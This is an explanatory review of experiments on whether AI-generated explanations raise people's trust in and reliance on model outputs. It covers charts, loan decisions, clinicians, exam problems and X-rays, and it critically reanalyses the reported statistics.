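*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) found a smaller effect with handwritten digits. When a classifier mistook a 6 for a 0, for example, some participants saw the most similar images from its training data, which were zeros that looked like sixes. In two experiments with 349 people in total, participants rated how correct the classifier's answers were on a five-point scale. Seeing such examples raised the ratings of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other, but didn't change the ratings of right answers. People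 still rated the mistakes as clearly wrong, since they could read the digits themselves.

A loan officer can't tell from the file whether an applicant will repay, so she has to rely more on the model and its explanations. This may make a faulty model hard to recognise. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), people failed to identify defective models from their attributions and relied mainly on the predictions instead.

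## Do generated explanations raise trust in the result?

When researchers add text to a result or a chart, people usually report somewhat more trust. Fewer researchers have checked whether people's decisions also change, and reported trust and decisions don't always change together.

Some of the evidence is self-reported. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the model's prediction, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. But all 12 read the same reports, and none rated the predictions alone. Their answers show how they thought the reports affected their trust, which may differ from what a before-and-after measurement would have found.

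### Seven charts with and without text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) made that comparison in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. They used charts from seven applications of machine learning, including credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rental and faulty circuit boards. One chart was a heat map that coloured the parts of a circuit board that had most influenced the model. Another was a "beeswarm" plot, which shows the SHAP values for a whole dataset as clouds of dots.

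Participants saw all seven charts twice, once with only a short description of the task and data, and once with added text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of them saw the charts without this text first. GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each chart and background information about the model being explained. Its text explained what that model does, what type of chart this is, how to read it and what it shows in this case, then added an analogy and a practical implication. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

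| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the model | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). But the average increase in trust was only about two-fifths of the standard deviation of individual changes, so a sizeable minority of people probably trusted the predictions no more with the text than without it.

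Trust rose for all seven charts, and the rise was statistically significant for six. Understanding rose most for the two charts that people had found hardest, by 0.41 points for the beeswarm plot and 0.53 for the circuit-board heat map. Results were similar overall in an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw text by GPT-4o in October 2025. Their understanding rose by 0.43 and their trust by 0.30.

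Participants who seldom used explainable AI tools gained more than those who used them often, possibly because the text mainly helps people who can't read the charts. However, 59% of participants said they used such tools at least once a week, which is surprisingly high for a general online panel. Some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

### Does understanding produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the increase in trust ran through understanding. They calculated how much each participant's average ratings changed when the text was present. Understanding rose by 0.351 points on average. Each additional point of understanding went with 0.682 additional points of trust, so the rise in understanding would account for 0.351 × 0.682, or 0.239 points of trust. The full calculation is:

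$$\underbrace{0.255}_{\text{total rise in trust}} = \underbrace{0.351 \times 0.682}_{\text{through understanding}} + \underbrace{0.016}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder is too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the part that ran through understanding was 0.115 to 0.380.

The researchers controlled only whether people saw the text, not how well they understood the model, so the results don't establish that better understanding led people to trust the predictions. Participants rated understanding and trust on the same page, and someone impressed by the text could have raised both ratings for that reason alone.

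Trust could also have raised the ratings of understanding. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if the two ratings swapped places in the analysis, about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in understanding would appear to result from greater trust. The analysis therefore shows that the two ratings rose together, but not which caused the other. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the text may have given people only an illusion of understanding.

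### Other reasons for the higher ratings

Only 75 of the 128 participants passed both attention checks and a question about whether they had answered honestly. The increases were slightly larger among these 75, at 0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results.

People evidently didn't need to spend longer with the text for their trust to increase. The text about the circuit board is about 200 words long, which would take most people most of a minute to read. The median time on that page, including the time needed to give the ratings, was 14.8 seconds, slightly shorter than on the page without the text. Many participants must have skimmed it, yet the circuit board had one of the two largest increases in trust. In the 2025 sample, the median time on a page almost doubled when there was text, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, but trust rose by about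 the same amount as in the main experiment.

The researchers' prompt also asked for "any relevant accuracy improvements" from the studies that the charts came from, so GPT-5.6 Sol ended the circuit-board text with results for inspectors who used such heat maps. Their balanced accuracy had risen from 88.6% to 96.3%, and the share of defects they found had risen from 82% to 93%. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on faulty and sound boards. It is reasonable to trust a system more after learning this, but the figures don't explain why the model flagged this particular board. To separate the effect of the figures from that of the explanation, the researchers would have needed to show the same figures beside the bare chart.

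Because everyone saw both versions, participants could also guess what the experiment was about. Understanding rose more among those who saw the charts without explanations first. They may have learned from the first round, or felt that a chart with an explanation deserved a higher rating than the one they had just seen without it.

Only the text differed between the two versions. The experiment never varied whether the predictions were right, so the results can't show whether people would have trusted a wrong prediction less. Three of the seven charts described how a model behaves across a whole dataset, not a single prediction. Trust "in the model's prediction" rose by almost the same amount for these charts (0.255) as for the other four (0.256), so participants may have been rating their general impression of the model.

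People may like text better than charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Occlusion-1 at first seemed to produce more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding, but once the researchers accounted for format, only its text version did better than a SHAP chart. They concluded that format often mattered more than content.

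### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured people's decisions as well as their ratings. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, each described by 11 facts such as income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right on seven of the ten, somewhat better than the roughly 60% people got right without help in a pilot study.

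The first group saw only the prediction. The second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart and a tool for changing the applicant's details and seeing the new prediction. The third got the same explanations through a conversation, using buttons to choose questions. For the fourth, the conversation also steered people back to the three facts that had most influenced their first decision. The fifth group could type any question, and GPT-4 agents ran the explanation methods and wrote the replies. Each group had 61 or 62 people.

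The researchers measured trust with three scales from a standard questionnaire. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who used the dashboard or either button-based conversation rated the system as more understandable and predictable, but not significantly higher for reliability and competence or for general trust. Those who used the GPT-4 agents didn't rate it significantly higher on any scale.

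No kind of conversation produced significantly more trust than the dashboard. He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard, but this claim rests on small differences that could easily be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button-based conversations. For a more objective measure, the researchers asked participants which three facts had most influenced their decisions and compared the answers with the model's SHAP ranking. The group with the GPT-4 agents scored significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations. This measure is imperfect because someone who knew what the model relied on but thought other facts mattered more would get a low score.

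Even so, it predicted good decisions better than people's own ratings did. Its correlation with final accuracy was 0.33, while people's ratings of how much the explanations had helped them understand the influential facts had a correlation of only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who gave higher ratings were also less likely to keep a right answer when the model was wrong. This is a reason for caution about the chart experiment, which measured understanding only by self-assessment.

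**Reliance.** Explanations of every kind had a large effect on what people decided:

| Group | Agreed with the model in the end | Switched after disagreeing | Switched from wrong to right answers | Kept right answers against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 31% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 57% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Conversation with buttons | 89% | 58% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
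| Conversation with steering | 85% | 57% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agents | 89% | 57% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People who initially disagreed with the model were almost twice as likely to change their minds if they had access to explanations. This helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The overall differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .059), and every group was less accurate on average than the model.

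The 11% for the GPT-4 agents is low, but it is based on very few decisions per person. Each participant saw only three cases with wrong advice, and the figure counts only those in which the person's first answer was right. The researchers had not preregistered this group and added it after the original experiment, so its members may have differed from the other participants. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and used a different mix of explanations, so the low figure can't be attributed to the generated prose alone.

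In an experiment by He and colleagues, explanations did not significantly raise general trust, but people who received them deferred to the model far more often. Had the researchers measured only general trust, they might have concluded that explanations made little difference.

### Clinicians' decisions about blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured trust and reliance among 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before operations. A decision-support system gave them advice in three formats: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The clinicians worked through six written cases in each format and made a decision before and after seeing the advice.

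When shown only the result, participants moved about halfway from their first decision to the system's advice, a weight of advice of roughly 0.50. Adding SHAP raised this to about 0.61, and adding a clinical explanation as well brought it to about 0.73. Trust scores also rose, by about 12% with SHAP and 20% with both.

Senior doctors changed the most. Faculty members' weight of advice rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the clinical explanation, while trainees in fellowship posts started at 0.61 and reached 0.77. The clinicians' departments differed too:

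| Weight of advice | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Among surgical staff, trust scores rose by 23% between the first format and the last, at least as much as among medical clinicians. The change in their weight of advice was small and not statistically significant, though the group was small enough that the experiment could have missed a real change in their decisions. A hospital that looked only at the trust scores would have expected surgical staff to follow the system much more closely than they did.

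The experiment tests the value of a clinical explanation, not the effect of having a language model write it. Because the clinicians saw the explanation together with SHAP, the results don't show whether the explanation alone would have moved them as far. Weight of advice measures how far people move towards advice, regardless of its quality. Moving three-quarters of the way towards advice about blood is an improvement if the advice is good, but could harm the patient if it is bad.

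In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's output didn't significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Most clinicians had already responded positively to the output alone, which may have left less room for improvement.

### What a rise in trust leaves open

People who report less trust in a system don't necessarily rely on it less. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, a well-known rule for judging whether a sore throat is likely to be a streptococcal infection. For two ways of explaining the AI's advice, clinicians reported less trust than they had in the Centor score, but they were more likely to agree with advice from the AI systems. The researchers suggest that the advice influenced clinicians'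 decisions even though they consciously felt they didn't trust it.

Even when people both report more trust in a system and follow it more often, the added trust may be justified, because they may have trusted a good model too little before. Truss and colleagues cite a radiology experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which explanations that set out a language model's reasoning improved diagnoses compared with its standard output. But HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models' explanations increased confidence even when the model was wrong.

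An average trust rating can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a bank's model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and adding narratives raises the loan officer's average trust by 0.25 points, about the same as in the chart experiment. Any of these changes would produce that average:

| Change in trust when the model is right | Change in trust when the model is wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
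| +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| +0.10 | +0.85 | +0.25 |

In the first row, the narratives help her tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the second, they increase her trust in both, and in the third, they increase her trust mostly in the wrong ones.

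## Can readers tell a wrong result from a right one by its explanation?

Added trust does little harm if it goes mostly to right results. To check this, researchers have to count how many right and wrong results people accept. Bansal, Wu and colleagues did so in a large experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Later studies cite the paper for the finding that explanations make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

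### Advice no better than people's own judgement

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all those they reviewed, the AI did better alone than people did with its help. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and people using the AI with 74.6%. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have raised their scores, even an irrelevant explanation.

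Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that counted most towards the predicted verdict. For the law-school questions, the explanation was a one- or two-sentence argument for the recommended answer. One of the researchers had prepared these arguments by hand and made those for wrong answers match the others in tone and length.

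Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone on any of the tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. On both beer reviews and law-school questions, people with explanations tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people shown explanations were about 5% more accurate than people shown only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

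### Factual questions with explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from an imaginary assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half had an explanation and half had links to three sources, and each participant saw every combination once. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct.

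| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers probably looked more plausible.

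Explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong ones by about 7, averaged over responses with and without sources. Sources were better at helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In responses without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. All the sources were real and most were accurate, so these results are little evidence of how readers would respond to broken or invented links.

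Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than people who had sources and didn't open them (24.2%). Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of that gap may come from more careful people opening them more often.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who noticed one had a good reason to reject the answer. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those with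 consistent explanations.

Kim and colleagues did not insert these contradictions themselves. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Agreement also fell only to about its level without any explanation (73.2%). Spotting the contradictions took no special knowledge, yet seven in ten people still gave Theta's answer.

### Exam problems with five kinds of text

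Participants in these experiments could often judge a result for themselves. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted people who could follow an explanation but not work out the answer. So they recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

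Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of $3. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They assigned about 25 people to each of five groups:

- The answer-only group saw the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer.
- The trace group also saw the full reasoning trace.
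- The summary group saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini.
- The one-sided group saw an argument for the answer by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.
- The two-sided group saw arguments by DeepSeek-V3 both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

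With half of the answers wrong, someone who accepted every answer would score 50%, and so, on average, would someone who tossed a coin.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
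| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

Their own figures don't support this. False trust was higher in the answer-only group than in any group with text. Compared with the answer-only group, the one-sided group accepted slightly more wrong answers, the trace group about as many, and the summary group slightly fewer. Traces did make people more likely to accept answers, but nearly all the extra answers they accepted were right. The trace group was at least as good as the two-sided group at telling right advice from wrong ($d'$ of 0.57 and 0.54). The one-sided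 group scored 0.44, the summary group 0.39 and the answer-only group 0.16.

In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to its members' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they recruited all five groups in the same way, so limited knowledge can't explain why this group did worse than the others. A simpler explanation is that the other groups had some text to base their judgments on.

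False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right 80% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, false trust would be about 15% to 18% in all five groups. So a developer can't assume the 40.9% would hold for a more accurate system.

### What groups of 25 can establish

The answer-only group had the highest false trust in the experiment and the two-sided group had the lowest, but converting the published percentages back into counts shows that they differ by only seven answers. Each group accepted 110 of the 192 answers it judged. Of these, 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 in the two-sided group.

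Palod and colleagues compare each of the other groups with the two-sided group, using regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems. Of the 12 comparisons about accepting or rejecting answers, two were statistically significant. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower in the answer-only group (p = .032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high in the one-sided group (p = .017).

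Both results are open to doubt because the researchers report no correction for making many comparisons, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard one. Their simpler comparisons of the same percentages also give intervals that include zero. For instance, the two-sided group scored 7.3 points higher than the answer-only group in correct judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The regression estimates are more precise than this, which is odd because allowing for several answers from the same person normally makes an estimate less precise.

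They did not test one-sided arguments, traces or summaries against the answer alone, although the claim that these create false trust depends on that comparison. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the best-supported difference is the increase in right answers accepted, which is about 14 points with traces or one-sided arguments (p of about .03 and .04). Even this result assumes that each person's answers are independent. The differences in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance.

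The researchers would have needed roughly 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7.3 points in wrong answers accepted. The study can rule out very large effects, such as an explanation that makes people accept nearly every wrong answer, but it can't rank the five kinds of text.

### Problems that people said they knew

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Palod and colleagues report accuracy for each level of familiarity:

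| Correct judgements | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best when they saw only the answer, so added text may distract someone who can already check the result. However, the percentages imply that the trace group made only 11 judgements on problems they said they knew, and the one-sided and two-sided groups 13 each, compared with 35 in the answer-only group. By chance, then, the answer-only group claimed to know more of the problems, which should have helped its overall score.

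The other two columns are more useful, because they cover the situation that the researchers wanted to study. Combining them and again working back to counts gives these acceptance rates for problems that people did not claim to know:

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 52% | 58% |
| One-sided | 72% | 59% |
| Trace | 74% | 53% |
| Summary | 63% | 54% |
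| Two-sided | 68% | 47% |

People who saw only the answer and didn't know the solution were, as expected, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the researchers had chosen suitable problems. With any of the texts, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but they still accepted around half of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues write that two-sided arguments work best for people who can't solve a problem confidently. Their figures support this for people who thought they might solve the problem, but among those who said they could not, the trace group had higher accuracy and lower false trust.

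### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgement, participants who had been given a text said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided arguments, 72.4% of two-sided arguments, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. The one-sided arguments were rated highest even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote them knowing only the problem and the answer, so they contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it.

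People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace helpful. The published rates imply that they accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found it helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they did not. Nearly all of the trace group's success in telling the two apart therefore came from people who did not find the trace helpful.

By contrast, people who found two-sided arguments helpful still rejected many wrong answers. They accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, which supports two-sided arguments better than the overall averages do.

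Participants gave these ratings after deciding whether the answer was right, so rejecting an answer may have led some of them to rate its explanation lower. The ratings could then partly result from the decisions rather than causing them.

### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compare two-sided arguments to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. The comparison assumes that the weaknesses are real. One of the problems asked for the value of

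$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

DeepSeek-R1 answered, correctly, that it is $\pi^2/4 - 2$. In the argument for this answer, DeepSeek-V3 explained that adding the integral to its mirror image removes the awkward $1+e^x$, which leaves

$$\int_0^{\pi/2} x^2\cos x\,dx = \frac{\pi^2}{4} - 2$$

In the argument against, it listed mistakes that somebody might make. For example, wrongly treating $x^2\cos x$ as an odd function could make the simplification fail, and getting −1 instead of 1 for a later integral would make the answer $\pi^2/4 + 2$. It didn't claim that DeepSeek-R1 had made either mistake.

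An alert reader who can't do the integral could still take such vague objections as a sign that the answer is right. If DeepSeek-V3 could point to an actual error in a wrong answer, the contrast would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If it can't find the error, it may object just as vaguely to wrong answers, and readers will learn only to be a little more suspicious of everything. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, and the researchers print only this example, in which the answer is right.

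Bansal and colleagues had tried a simpler form of the idea in 2021. For reviews, they highlighted the words that supported the AI's verdict in one colour and the words that supported the opposite verdict in another. For the law-school questions, they showed arguments for the AI's two most likely answers. Explaining both sides seemed to reduce the harm from wrong recommendations in a pilot study, but in the main experiment people were no more accurate with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones on any of the three tasks (p values from .40 to .68). The main experiment had about 100 people per group, each making up to 50 judgements, so it was a much larger test than the one with exam problems.

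They also tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer, and a counterargument may not be enough for that. The exam participants only had to accept or reject an answer, which may be one reason two-sided arguments looked better there.

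### Checking the text or following the advice

As with the loan officer, people may make more correct decisions only because they follow mostly good advice more often. Suppose a share $p$ of an AI's answers is right, and explanations raise the acceptance of right answers by $\Delta H$ and of wrong ones by $\Delta F$. If people only have to accept or reject each answer, their accuracy changes by

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = p\,\Delta H - (1-p)\,\Delta F$$

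In the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, so simply accepting more answers could not have raised anyone's score.

Correct judgements nevertheless increased in both. They rose by 4 to 7 points on the exam problems, depending on the text. On the factual questions, they rose from 44.5% to 47.7% with explanations alone, which could be due to chance. These results are weak evidence that explanations do more than persuade.

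The formula also shows why a developer might include explanations even if they mislead some readers. On Kim and colleagues' figures, people would be most accurate with sources alone if Theta were right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources and an explanation if it were right more often. Current systems usually do far better than that on factual questions, so adding explanations would probably increase the number of correct decisions. But people would also reject fewer of the wrong answers, which may matter more in medicine than in a quiz.

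In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a language model's reasoning improved diagnoses, which is evidence that explanations can help in skilled work. Someone reading a scan can check the model's reasoning against it, so an explanation is more likely to expose a mistake than it would be on an exam problem the reader can't solve. But diagnoses could also have improved because participants followed a mostly accurate model more closely. To tell which happened, one would need to know how often participants accepted the model's right diagnoses and how often they accepted its wrong ones.

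The prover-verifier experiment gives clearer evidence that people were checking the solutions, because they became better at telling valid maths solutions from invalid ones. They could redo the steps themselves, and the model had been trained to make its solutions easy to verify. In the other experiments, nobody trained a model to do this, and for many of the explanations the researchers had told a language model to defend the answer whether it was right or wrong.

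Readers may not check an explanation well even when they have the evidence to do so. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using the applicants' CVs and a system's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate, and the researchers had set the other three 40% too low. They expected explanations to draw attention to the mismatch between a low score and a good CV. Participants' ratings differed more from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, which means many of them noticed that something was wrong. But participants who received explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who received none. Explanations made little difference for the accurate scores.

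## What happens when the result is right and the explanation is wrong?

A bank can be right to refuse a loan and still send the applicant a letter that wrongly gives her steady income as the reason. Small language models often make this kind of mistake, stating the result correctly but misreporting the reason. The applicant may sense that the explanation is wrong and reject a sound decision, or she may accept the decision and learn something false from the explanation.

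*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that unfaithful explanations can make people distrust outputs that would have helped them. That can happen only if readers notice the explanation is faulty, which depends on what it gets wrong. If an AI names a bird correctly but describes its blue head as grey, anyone with the photograph can see the mistake. But if a letter explaining a decision misstates whether an applicant's income counted for or against her, she has nothing to compare it with.

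### Heat maps in the wrong place

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people online to guess the ages of people in photographs. There were about 83 participants in each version of the task, and each made about ten guesses. Most saw a model's prediction before guessing, and some also saw a heat map of the pixels that had supposedly mattered most to the model. The predictions always came from the same model, but the researchers used three kinds of map:

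- Strong maps came from that model. They mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- Spurious maps came from a different model, trained on altered photographs in which the brightness of the background gave away the person's age. They often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Random maps came from no model at all and highlighted a patch near the edge of the picture.

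Chu and colleagues measured what they call trust by how close a person's guess was to the model's prediction. This actually measures reliance, and a closer guess means more reliance.

| Shown with the prediction | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) | Change in distance from the prediction, in years (95% interval) | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | | | 8.4 |
| Strong map | 5.37 | −0.4 (−1.1 to +0.4) | 8.0 |
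| Spurious map | 5.05 | +0.5 (−0.4 to +1.2) | 8.5 |
| Random map | 4.71 | +0.5 (−0.3 to +1.5) | 8.7 |

Even the random maps scored above the midpoint of the rating scale. However, a single question covered both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A coloured patch on a wall is easy to understand, so some people may have answered only the first part.

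None of the changes in distance was statistically significant, and Chu and colleagues conclude that faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust. But their results are compatible with both no loss of reliance and a loss large enough to matter to a designer. The baseline distance between guesses and the prediction was 3.7 years in their analysis, and random maps could have brought guesses 0.3 years closer or pushed them 1.5 years further away, a 40% increase.

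The overall figures also mix good predictions with bad ones. Rejecting a prediction does the most harm when it is close to the true age and the person's own guess is not. In those cases, random maps increased the distance between the guess and the prediction by 0.4 years, but the interval (−1.5 to +2.2) is too wide to conclude much. The interval was much narrower (−0.4 to +0.4) when both were close to the true age, but in those cases the two numbers have to be close to each other, whatever the person thinks of the map.

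Some participants noticed that the maps were faulty. One who saw random maps gave the predictions less weight because the model seemed to be looking in the wrong places. Another wrote that it did a poor job of recognising faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This person could judge the ages directly and so had little need for the map. The researchers had told participants how accurate the model was, and suspected that this made them more forgiving. When they withheld that information from two more groups, the faulty maps still had no significant effect.

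### Chest X-rays with accurate and inaccurate explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI, which named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both.

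Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. They rated correctness about the X-ray, so an explanation could score well without accurately describing the model's computation. In one case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled food or fluid in the lungs), but its explanations scored poorly. Participants who saw those explanations were less accurate than those who saw only the AI's advice.

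More generally, when the advice was right, people were less accurate with worse explanations, which means they rejected good advice more often when it was poorly explained. This pattern was weaker for written explanations than for heat maps. When the advice was right but the explanation was in the lower half for correctness, people who had only text were 6.6 percentage points more accurate than people who had only heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than people who had both.

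When the advice was wrong, however, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. The most likely reason is that they agreed more readily with anything explained in words. This makes people less likely to reject a right result because of a bad explanation, but also more likely to accept a wrong result. Participants spent no longer on cases with inaccurate explanations than on those with accurate ones, so they don't seem to have stopped to think about the mistakes.

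A faulty explanation may also make people less sure of a result without making them reject it. Participants could say that a finding was "maybe" or "definitely" present. They chose "definitely" most often when both the advice and the explanation were good, although the statistical model behind this comparison fitted the data poorly.

Kayser and colleagues report that heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with no explanation, when the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice. That figure combines poor explanations of right advice with good explanations of wrong advice, so we can't tell from it how much right advice people rejected. Some of the differences between formats are also no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The researchers selected model-generated explanations rather than randomly assigning good and bad ones to the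 same X-ray, so a blurry X-ray, for example, could make both the explanation worse and the diagnosis harder.

### Birds and buildings

In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues had 136 people with different levels of expertise identify birds with an AI's help. A related paper by the team, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), gives an example in which the AI correctly names a Cerulean Warbler but explains that "this is a small bird with a white belly and a grey head". The error is presumably the head colour, since the male's head is blue.

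*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect explanations made people identify birds less accurately in a study by Morrison and colleagues, and that non-experts were affected most. This would make sense if non-experts can spot the error but can't name the bird. Someone who has never heard of a Cerulean Warbler can see that the head isn't grey, as the explanation claims, so she has a reason to doubt the name and no way to confirm it. An expert sees the same mistake but still recognises the bird. However, the study also included wrong advice, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from people accepting wrong names.

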